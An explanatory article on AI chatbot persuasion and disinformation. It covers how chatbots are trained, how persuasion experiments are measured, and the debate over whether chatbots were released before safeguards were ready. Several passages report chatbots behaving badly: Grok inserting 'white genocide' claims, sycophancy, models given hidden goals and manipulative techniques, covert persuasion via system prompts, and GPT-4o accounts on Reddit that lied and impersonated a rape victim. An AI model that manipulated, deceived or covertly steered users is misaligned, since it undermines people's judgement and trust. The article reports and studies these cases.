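# Persuasion and Disinformation by AI Chatbots, and the Case That They Were Released Before Safeguards Were Ready

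## What chatbots are, how they can mislead, and how persuasion is measured

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. People use chatbots for recipes, computer code, medical questions and arguments about politics. A chatbot can explain a tax or argue for it, and can get the facts wrong in either case. Critics say the companies released chatbots without adequate safeguards against persuasion and false information. The companies and some researchers reply that the danger is smaller or better controlled than the critics think.

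Chatbots have a very large audience. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and CTV News reported that it had 900 million weekly users by late February 2026. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion by 29 September. A month later, Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's app had passed a billion monthly users. The two totals can't be added together to count people, because many people use both services and OpenAI counts weekly users while Google counts monthly ones.

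### From text to conversation

Every chatbot contains a large language model, a huge set of adjustable numbers (parameters) used to predict what comes next in a text. To train the model, developers collect text, much of it from the web, and use software to split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the training program adjusts the parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters that had been trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

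The model writes by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating. This first stage of training rewards likely text, which is not always true. Accurate sentences are common in the training material, so the model reproduces a lot of accurate information. But a false sentence that fits the pattern can score as well as a true one, so a chatbot can describe a court case or a medical study that looks real but never existed.

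After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers teach it to do so through post-training. They show the model sample conversations with good replies, and then people compare alternative replies and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the chatbot toward replies that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI demonstrated the method in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Post-training also teaches the model to refuse some requests. If the training favours declining a request for, say, a fraudulent email, the model develops a tendency to decline. Because it learns this tendency from examples, it may respond differently when the same request is worded another way.

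Chatbots trained on human ratings can learn to flatter users at the expense of accuracy, a tendency called sycophancy, partly because people sometimes prefer agreement to correction. A developer could also choose another target, such as persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion, then had chatbots send the highest-scoring of a dozen or more candidate replies.

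The easiest way to change a model's behaviour after release is the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages and that the user normally never sees. It can set a tone, forbid a topic or tell the model to promote a cause. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, without retraining either one. For one group of users, they added an instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other users had the same service without the instruction.

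Many chatbots can also search the web. The model writes a query, and software fetches pages and adds their text to the conversation for the model to use in its answer. Search gives the model facts newer than its training data, but the answer can then be only as good as the pages retrieved.

### Persuasion, manipulation and false information

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them, whether the reasons given are good or bad. Manipulation is deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses so that they cannot weigh the reasons for themselves. Misinformation is any false or misleading claim, whatever the intent. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive.

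Suppose a 70-year-old woman asks a chatbot whether to get a flu vaccination. An answer that explains her risk of serious illness, and how far the vaccine lowers it, is persuasion few would object to. An answer that shames her for endangering her grandchildren, or invents a deadline to hurry her, is manipulation. If the chatbot relies on an out-of-date page and tells her that her clinic has run out of vaccine, it has given her misinformation. If somebody wrote that page to keep people away from the clinic, the chatbot has passed on disinformation.

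Writers disagree about whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, class it as a harmful kind. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word "persuasion" for giving reasons that people can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. The disagreement is partly about wording, but it also affects measurement. Comparing people's opinions before and after a conversation captures any change of mind, however the chatbot caused it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure both how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much it sways people. They count the use of such a technique as a harm even when it fails, because it bypasses the person's judgement.

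### Four routes to harm

Chatbots can mislead people by four routes, which differ mainly in who, if anyone, means it to happen.

A campaign, a government or the developer itself can instruct a chatbot to persuade the people who talk to it. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite this episode to illustrate the fear that a company could steer millions of users through a system prompt or training. Most persuasion experiments study chatbots that have been instructed to persuade, since a researcher can write the instruction and measure its effect.

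A propagandist can also use a chatbot to produce articles, comments or translations, and then publish them elsewhere. The audience never talks to the chatbot, so its skill in conversation hardly matters. The propagandist benefits because the text costs less to produce.

Chatbots can also repeat false claims from the text they were trained on or the pages they retrieve. The source may be mistaken, or someone who knows how chatbots find information may have published the falsehood for them to pick up, a practice known as source seeding.

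A chatbot can steer a user toward a bad belief or a harmful choice without anyone intending it. For example, a model whose training rewarded agreeable answers might encourage a man who says he plans to stop taking his medication, even though its developer would have preferred a different answer.

Experiments do not always cleanly separate intended from unintended influence. In one condition, Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it a hidden goal without asking for those techniques, and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The second condition shows how much the model manipulates without being asked to. But the model was still pursuing a goal set by a researcher, so the result is weaker evidence about the man with the medication than it may seem.

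### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose that 2,000 adults rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agree that their city should charge drivers to enter the centre. Their average answer is 44. Half of them, chosen at random, then talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for the charge. The other half, the control group, talk with the same chatbot about gardening. Afterwards everyone rates the proposal again, and the averages are 55 in the group that heard the arguments and 45 in the control group.

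The effect is 55 minus 45, or 10 points. The group that heard the argument rose 11 points, from 44 to 55, but the control group rose one point without hearing any argument, and the other group would probably have done the same. Answering a question twice can shift an answer slightly, and so can talking to an agreeable chatbot for ten minutes. People who seek out political conversations with chatbots probably differ from people who don't, but the comparison is fair because random assignment spreads such differences evenly over two large groups.

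Researchers usually call this a 10 percentage-point effect because the scale runs to 100. The figure is an average, so everyone might have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of the group by 50 and the rest not at all. It does not mean that ten people in every hundred changed sides.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation in the example is 25, the effect is 10 divided by 25, or 0.4 standard deviations. If opinions were more tightly clustered, with a standard deviation of 15, the same 10-point effect would be 0.67 standard deviations.

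A third way to report the result, which tends to sound the most dramatic, is to compare the share of supporters in each group, counting everyone above 50 as a supporter. If the answers in each group form a bell-shaped curve around the average, about 42% of the control group and about 58% of the other group support the charge. That is a gap of 16 percentage points in the share of people, not in the average rating. Many people were close to 50, so a modest increase in their ratings was enough to count them as supporters.

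A real study shows the same spread. Velez and colleagues gave some participants a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of basic income. The effect was 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on the study's five-point scale, which would be about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers treated one of their questions as a yes-or-no ballot, the shift was 21 percentage points. It was that large partly because they counted neutral answers as votes against, so a step from neutral to mild support counted as a whole new vote. The 95% confidence interval for the shift, which allows for chance in who was assigned to which group, ran from 16.9 to 24.9 points.

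In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments like the invented one. British adults rated their agreement with several statements on a political issue, talked with a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and rated the statements again. Simon puts the typical effect at around 10 points and compares it to the change in someone who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine.

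The measured effect of a chatbot depends heavily on what the control group does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a control group that chatted about a neutral, non-political topic, so its figures measure the whole effect of hearing a case. The control group of Akbulut and colleagues read information cards that already leaned to one side, so their figures measure only what a conversation adds to slanted reading. A reader comparing the two studies could easily conclude that one chatbot is weaker than the other when only the control groups differ.

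A chatbot may also change people's opinions without changing what they do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which chatbots' effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Some experiments therefore add a decision with money at stake, such as whether to give part of a small bonus to charity.

### Frequency and duration

An experiment of this kind measures the effect of a persuasive conversation, but not how often people would otherwise have one, because the researchers arrange the conversations and pay people to take part. If one adult in fifty ever discussed the driving charge with a chatbot that argued for it, a 10-point effect on those people would move the average opinion of the city's adults by 0.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubted in 2025 that many people would sustain such demanding political discussions outside a paid survey. Velez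 and colleagues built their service to test persuasion in ordinary use.

A rating taken minutes after a conversation also can't show whether the change will last, so researchers have to question the same people again later. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited five to ten months and found that, among the people who answered again, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

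## The critics' case: released to the public before the safeguards were ready

Critics were warning about systems like ChatGPT before researchers had run most of the persuasion experiments. No single critic set out the whole case in one place. Put together from their writings, it runs like this:

1. Developers knew that their models produce fluent falsehoods and that propagandists could use them.
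2. Releasing a model to the whole public multiplies both deliberate misuse and accidents.
3. Developers knew that their safeguards were incomplete.
4. Competition rewarded speed.
5. Much of the cost falls on people who never agreed to bear it.

Therefore developers should have waited, or should have started with far fewer users.

### From a 2021 paper to the pause letter

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system that stitches word sequences together by probability, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to language from people who mean something by it. The paper warned of text that sounds like a person's when no person is accountable for it. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team when she worked on the paper, and Fortune (2023) reported that it contributed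 to Google's decision to fire her. No chatbot of this kind had a mass audience yet. The paper mainly recommended that developers plan before building models and collect only as much training text as they can document.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, warned about ChatGPT within two weeks of its launch. Marcus (2022), in *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves*, called such systems "a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society". In a version of the same essay for Scientific American, *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, he wrote that Russian troll farms spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 American election, while a propagandist could now own a custom-trained model for less than $500,000. He argued that the model's mistakes would hardly matter to a propagandist trying to spread confusion.

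The next warning came from researchers at OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown, who had held a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), they concluded with "high confidence" that language models would be useful for influence operations, meaning organised and usually concealed efforts to shift opinion. They reasoned that a propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that believes it, so safeguards can intervene at any of these four stages. They did not ask for a halt to building such models, and they thought a complete one extremely unlikely. They also endorsed no particular safeguard.

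The February 2023 essay *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* comes closest of all these writings to the conclusion above. Marcus and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, wrote it after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. It calls for governments to pause large-scale deployment until they have a working safety framework, while research continues. Its model is the drug trial, which starts with a few people and expands only when regulators have seen enough evidence.

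A month later, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By early May, 27,565 people had signed, including Marcus and Elon Musk. Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023) reported that Marcus signed out of concern about misinformation and feared that digital manipulation would make the 2024 election a "train wreck". But the pause would have left ChatGPT available to the public, so critics who thought it was already unsafe should have asked for a different measure.

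### What each premise needs

The first premise requires that the people who decided on release had warnings specific enough to act on, and had them in time. Proof that somebody at the company had read the research is not enough. OpenAI researchers took part in Goldstein and colleagues' project, whose workshop was held 13 months before ChatGPT's launch, so the general warning had certainly reached the company. Marcus also wrote in 2022 that these models had no way to reason. That is no longer true of the best models, but the premise requires only that they sometimes produce convincing falsehoods. Developers can answer that they knew the harm was possible but not that it was probable, since Goldstein and colleagues called their own task "inherently speculative".

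Arithmetic supports the part of the second premise about accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every million conversations, and 10,000 people each have one conversation a week, that happens about once in two years. With a billion people, it happens a thousand times a week. The part about misuse is less straightforward. Goldstein and colleagues expected cheap text to attract more propagandists. They also expected campaigns to become harder to find, because investigators often catch them through copied messages. These effects matter only if the cost of writing was holding propagandists back and they had no comparable tool before the public release. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, objects more generally that chatbots should be compared with what people would have done without them, which might have been to find a worse answer elsewhere.

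Evidence that the safeguards were incomplete appeared almost at once. Scientific American reports that the independent researcher Shawn Oakley asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines in the style of disinformation, and it made up a medical journal study in which a Covid-19 vaccine worked for only about 2 people in 100. Goldstein and colleagues listed a weakness for every safeguard they considered. For example, a short social media post has little room for a statistical mark identifying it as machine-written, and if one developer marks its text, propagandists can switch to another's model. However, the missing safeguards justify a delay only if delaying would have supplied them. Much of the work Goldstein and colleagues list belongs to social media platforms, governments and educators, so no developer could have finished it by waiting.

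To illustrate the effect of competition, Marcus and Rempel Garner compared two Microsoft chatbots. In 2016 the company withdrew one called Tay after it produced racist messages. In 2023, while competing with Google, it released the Bing chatbot, probably knowing of disturbing incidents in earlier use. Goldstein and colleagues argued more generally that a company that vets its customers carefully will lose some of them to a company that doesn't, and that propagandists will go to the second company too. OpenAI at first made businesses and programmers explain what they wanted its models for, but later replaced this with a faster, more automated sign-up. The argument assumes that companies would have taken more care without rivals, which a quick release doesn't prove by itself. Competition can also discourage carelessness, because customers may leave a chatbot that embarrasses them.

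The fifth premise goes back to Bender and colleagues, who wrote that the risks and benefits of language technology "do not accrue to the same people". Their first example was that emissions from training language models would contribute to climate change that harms people in the Maldives, though nobody was building such models for their language, Dhivehi. They also described a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software rendered "good morning" in his Arabic Facebook post as "attack them" in Hebrew. Economists call a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders a negative externality. *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes a book in which Marcus accused AI companies of expecting citizens to absorb such costs "without them paying a nickel".

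This premise holds only if the harm to outsiders is substantial and greater than their gains. They may gain a lot, for instance from a medical treatment that researchers find sooner with a chatbot's help.

### Would waiting have helped?

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion also requires that people would have learned something useful during the delay. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises an argument by Joshua Gans that depends on whether a release is reversible. A company that can withdraw or repair its system can learn about harms from real use and act on them. Testing before release is worth more when the company can't do this, provided that the tests can find the harms.

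A drug-style trial would find some of these failures. If a chatbot often invents medical studies, the first thousand users would probably see it happen. But a trial of 10,000 people, even one lasting months, would probably miss the one-in-a-million failure in the earlier example.

Reversibility also depends on the kind of release. A company can change or withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers, though that doesn't undo harm already done to users. It can't recall a model that other people have downloaded. When Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days in November 2022, Marcus pointed out that others could still copy the published recipe. On Gans's reasoning, the case for waiting is therefore stronger for downloadable models than for ChatGPT, the product that provoked most of the criticism. A company must also be willing to withdraw its chatbot. Georgetown Law (2025) proposed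 recalling chatbots whose makers cannot stem dangerous sycophancy, but doubted that firms would take such steps if doing so reduced their revenue.

### The comparison with social media

By 2026 the critics were focused less on whether companies should have waited and more on who should check on them now. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, draws three lessons from the social media industry.

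Critics argue that outside checks shouldn't depend on a company's goodwill. Social media companies voluntarily opened some of their data to researchers, then later restricted access. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, and in 2023 Twitter ended free data access for academics and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Chatbot companies also choose their own safety tests and publish their own results. Chatbots are harder to study than social media because researchers can collect public posts, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation.

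Belli's second lesson is about privacy. A social network may infer from someone's clicks that she owns a dog, but a chatbot user may type in her diagnosis or a secret she has told nobody else. OpenAI now shows advertisements to some of its users.

His third lesson is about incentives and starts with the "rabbit holes" that researchers blamed on recommendation software designed to hold people's attention. An opinion article in the Miami Herald applies the same reasoning to chatbots, arguing that advertising rewards long sessions and flattery prolongs them. It answers the objection that a chatbot is not a social network by arguing that the business model is what matters.

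The strength of that reply depends on how similar the business models are. A subscriber on a fixed monthly fee brings in the same revenue however long they use the chatbot, so the comparison fits free chatbots with advertising better than paid ones. Chatbots are worse in another respect, because a chatbot company's own product writes the answers, while a social network mostly passes on what its users write. Schneier (2026) adds in *AI Chatbots and Trust* that AI will affect more of people's lives than social media did, including how they learn, write laws and diagnose diseases.

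Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a legal duty of care, which would require chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors. It argues that the risks are well known, that no federal law specifically requires companies to test for them, and that companies can drop voluntary promises. By its account, large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Kampmark's *Defective products* (2026) describes lawsuits in which state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of prioritizing winning the AI race over safety.

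Under a duty of care, critics would need to show only that a company failed to guard against a harm it could have foreseen. They would not have to show that ChatGPT should have been held back in 2022, which is the hardest part of the original argument. But the duty in this form covers children, so it would do little about a chatbot that misleads adults about politics.

### Too persuasive, too unreliable or too powerful

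Critics often combine three complaints: that chatbots are too persuasive, that they are too unreliable, and that their makers are too powerful. Any one of these could be true without the others.

Marcus's 2022 essay was mainly about unreliability, which a developer can address by making its chatbot more accurate. But greater accuracy might make the persuasion problem worse. Goldstein and colleagues thought a skilled propagandist might persuade people better with a model whose output stayed close to the truth than with one whose output was often false. In their 2026 comparison of chatbots with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a campaign with the most capable AI could defeat a rival with the stronger case without using any falsehoods.

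The critics disagreed over these complaints in March 2023. The pause letter cited the *Stochastic Parrots* paper in its first footnote, but within days Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed that machine-made media should be labeled and that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI. But they thought the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies. They saw the concentration of power in a few hands as the immediate problem, and argued that whoever builds a chatbot is responsible for what it produces.

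### Who decides what a chatbot will argue for

Whoever decides what a chatbot will argue for can influence its users, even when they all have equal access. If both sides in a referendum on a housing tax can use the same highly persuasive chatbot at the same price, neither has an advantage in access, but the company that runs it can still favor one side. The company can train the chatbot to argue for the tax and decline requests to argue against it, or to give one side forceful arguments and the other a cautious summary of the pros and cons. The more that votes depend on what chatbots tell people, the more power the company has over the result.

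The company wouldn't need to publish anything false. It would help the company if there were few rival chatbots and users couldn't see the instructions. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods can serve censors, warns that the small number of large suppliers creates "concentrated points of control". The same training methods that teach a model to refuse to write a fraudulent email could also teach it to refuse to criticise a government.

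Strictly limiting who may use a model is one of the obvious remedies for misuse, but it puts the critics in a difficult position. Goldstein and colleagues noted that such limits keep some propagandists out but concentrate power in the companies that set them. Critics who mainly fear propagandists will want the limits, while those who mainly fear the companies may prefer models that anyone, including propagandists, can download and run.

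Velez and colleagues doubt that a company could use this power both effectively and in secret. They argue that the chatbot would have to raise politics more often or argue more forcefully to have larger effects, and that outsiders could detect the change by giving it the same prompts over time. That method works best when a company alters a chatbot people have already tested. If the chatbot was slanted from the start, auditors would have no earlier answers to compare and would have to compare it with other companies' chatbots.

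## The replies from developers and from sceptics of mass persuasion

Developers and sceptics of mass persuasion give the critics two independent replies. Developers argue that chatbots become safe through wide use. Sceptics argue that even a very persuasive chatbot would change public opinion little, because most people will never listen to its full argument. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, quotes that remark and argues that this power has not appeared in real elections.

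### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its policy iterative deployment. It releases a system, watches how people use it, fixes what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next, more capable system. The policy goes back to GPT-2, a 2019 text generator that the company first held back for fear of misuse and then released in stages. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says that this fear was misplaced in retrospect, but that it led OpenAI to iterative deployment.

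The company gave its reasons in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, and again in *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.)

Some misuse surprises developers. In a review written before ChatGPT, OpenAI said it had prepared for misleading political text from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a model for writing code. But users also produced spam for dubious medical products and acted out racist fantasies, which the company had emphasized less in its first risk assessments. Before release, developers can test only for failures that somebody has thought of, so more months of checking for political propaganda would not have turned up the medical spam.

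OpenAI also argues that gradual progress gives people and governments time to adjust. For example, a teacher who sees a chatbot write mediocre essays can change how she sets homework before a better chatbot arrives. This works only if progress comes in steps. OpenAI says it once expected a sudden leap to AGI, which would have made practice with weaker systems less informative. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

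Experience with real users should also improve the safeguards. OpenAI uses several layers of them, including trained refusals and monitoring after release, so that a failure causes harm only if it gets past every layer. The monitoring works only once people are using the product. Altman says the company should start cautiously where it is uncertain and relax its limits as evidence comes in.

Finally, withholding a useful product deprives people of its benefits. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported OpenAI's finding that people used its models to detect scams three times as often as to create them. Withholding the models would have prevented both uses. But the ratio doesn't measure harm, because a swindler can send one message to 10,000 people, while someone who checks a suspicious email may protect only herself. Persuasiveness can also be beneficial, since chatbots have talked some people out of conspiracy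 theories.

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of release shifted. Two years later it named some alternatives to general release, such as limiting a model to trusted users or releasing tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Neither document gives a threshold for making such a change.

OpenAI has since grown more confident in iterative deployment, but has also qualified its support. Its *Ten years* (2025), written by Altman, calls the policy one of the company's best decisions and says it has become the industry standard. In April 2026 Altman wrote that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company might at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

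On 30 November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's launch, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they propose that AI laboratories agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. This is close to the safeguards-first order the critics had always wanted. But the thresholds are for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, and the proposed measure is perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text, not how well it persuades or how often it misleads.

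Altman and Brockman also wrote that a September pause in training came "at a real competitive cost", which supports the critics' premise that competition rewards speed. Still, developers can delay when they think the stakes are high enough. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as intended).

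### The public as test subjects

Critics reply that learning from real use makes the public the test subjects. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry could get away with it. Most people who use a chatbot have not agreed to anything like a drug trial, where volunteers know they are taking part and someone outside the company can stop the trial.

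Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's account of GPT-2's release. He had worked on it and said the cautious release was a form of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had shared lessons at each stage. He argued that OpenAI was treating its caution as a mistake, which shifted the burden of proof onto anyone who wanted to slow down.

His objection suggests two meanings of "gradual". With GPT-2, OpenAI widened access to one model in steps. With ChatGPT, it offered each new model to a huge public, and only the improvement from one model to the next was gradual. Giving society time to adjust is a reason to keep improvements small, but not a reason to release each one to everyone at once. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubted that the improvements were even small enough. Nolan also noted that OpenAI's post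 left out staged deployment, in which a developer tests a model on a small group before offering it to a larger one.

Iterative deployment is also a weaker defence against the charge that chatbots slowly shift opinion than against the charge that they can produce spam. A company can find medical spam in its records, but those records won't show that a woman came away from a chat slightly more hostile to a tax. The company also has no similar person who missed the conversation to compare her with. To look for such changes, Velez and colleagues had to assign 3,160 people at random to different chatbots and question them about their views. A developer could do the same with its own customers, but that would be the kind of experiment on the public that Chaudhry complained about.

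### Getting people to listen

The sceptics mostly accept the laboratory results. Hackenburg and colleagues found in a 2026 comparison that chatbots were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, in which a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance. *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 about a news feature in the journal Science, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI, which suggests how much the first step matters.

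A 10-point effect on those 73 people would move the average opinion of the 8,000 by 0.09 points. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would double that figure, and so would finding another 73 willing people. But the audience could grow a hundredfold, whereas the effect on each person is limited by a scale that stops at 100. If the sceptics are right about this, developments that bring chatbots more political conversations are the ones to watch.

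Some American campaigns tried chatbots in text messages to voters before the 2026 midterm elections. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted. Conversations in the 2025 British experiments lasted nine minutes on average, so the 1.7% is a better guide to how many people the chatbot had a chance to influence than the share who stayed for an hour.

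The cost of finding an audience also offsets much of what a campaign saves by using a chatbot. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that includes this cost and puts the price of persuading one voter at $48 to $75 with a chatbot, against $100 by ordinary methods. With a million dollars, a campaign would persuade about 10,000 voters by ordinary methods and 13,000 to 21,000 with chatbots. Any campaign would benefit from that advantage, but it is much smaller than one might expect from the low price of machine-written text.

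### Firm opinions and small campaign effects

Research from before ChatGPT supports the sceptics' second obstacle, firm opinions. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns' use of methods such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Campaigns sometimes persuaded voters they contacted months ahead, but the effect had faded by election day. Contact worked better in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where people can't simply follow their party. Kalla also co-wrote the cost estimate and the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, so these parts of the sceptics' evidence come from overlapping teams.

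Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested whether political advertisements with small average effects had large effects on some people. They showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign to 34,000 people in 59 experiments. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small for Democrats and Republicans, and for attacks and praise. A campaign therefore couldn't have done much better by choosing its audience differently.

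Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. Simon reports that in the 2025 experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than fixed messages, depending on the model. That alone doesn't explain the gap between one point for a presidential advertisement and about ten for a chatbot, because even the fixed messages must have moved people by several points. Much of the difference probably comes from the subject. Most Americans had strong views on Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, but few people have strong views on every policy a researcher might ask about. The evidence from campaigns is therefore more reassuring about contests between famous candidates than about a local referendum or a new issue.

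Tadepalli adds that people who agree to take part in a persuasion experiment probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This argument is weaker, because participants sign up for a paid survey and many would do so whatever they thought about the topic.

### Demand for false claims

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation Reloaded?*, apply similar reasoning to falsehoods. They argue that a larger supply of misinformation spreads further only if people want more of it than they can already get. A man who is convinced that vaccines are poison already has more websites to read than he has time for, so a machine-written one adds little. His neighbour, who gets her news from a national broadcaster, didn't see the old sites and won't see the new one. Better quality matters less than it seems to, because propagandists could already write polished articles and doctor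 photographs, and a willing audience doesn't insist on polish. Personalised messages still have to reach the person they were written for.

Goldstein and colleagues had predicted that making text cheaper to produce would attract more propagandists. If demand limits the spread of disinformation more than supply does, as some sceptics argue, the newcomers would mostly compete for the same small audience.

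The argument is strong for material that people choose to read but much weaker for a chatbot's answers. The woman who asked about flu vaccination was not looking for the false page that her chatbot passed on. Mass use of chatbots could therefore expose people to misinformation they would never have looked for.

### Results from the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had changed many minds, he reasons, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

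This doesn't rule out much, because Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect. An AI-generated video also can't argue back, so its failure is weak evidence about how well AI persuades in conversation. The low response to the campaign's text messages is better evidence for the sceptics, because it directly measures how hard it is to get people to respond.

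The sceptics' argument about attention also applies better to campaigns than to developers. A campaign has to interrupt people, while more than a billion people already choose to use chatbots. 虎嗅网 makes this point and warns that if people come to search, shop and learn about politics through a single AI service, small effects could add up to great power for its owner. The sceptics can answer that users rarely open a chatbot for a political argument, and Velez and colleagues conclude from their field experiment that surveys probably overstate the danger.

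### An intermediate view

Forethought, a research organisation, has published a view between the two. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, holding attention, starting movements and deceiving people as well as winning arguments. On this measure, Linch places current AI between the average person and the average professional, such as a salesperson or diplomat. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch estimates that AI ranks between professionals and the very best human persuaders in the laboratory, but between ordinary people and professionals in the world at large.

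The lower estimate rests partly on how quickly businesses have adopted language models. Linch observes that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted them no faster than other office work has, and far more slowly than software engineers have. Salespeople have good reason to use a tool that persuades customers. But much of their job is finding customers and getting meetings, so slow adoption could reflect the difficulty of getting customers' attention rather than a lack of persuasive skill in the models.

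Experiments may also understate how persuasive chatbots can be, because researchers usually forbid them to deceive people. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When contractors rated its written arguments for OpenAI, it scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran accounts on the forum, the model reached the 98th percentile. Those accounts lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. The tests also used different measures, since the first relied on ratings of quality and the second counted people who said they had changed their minds.

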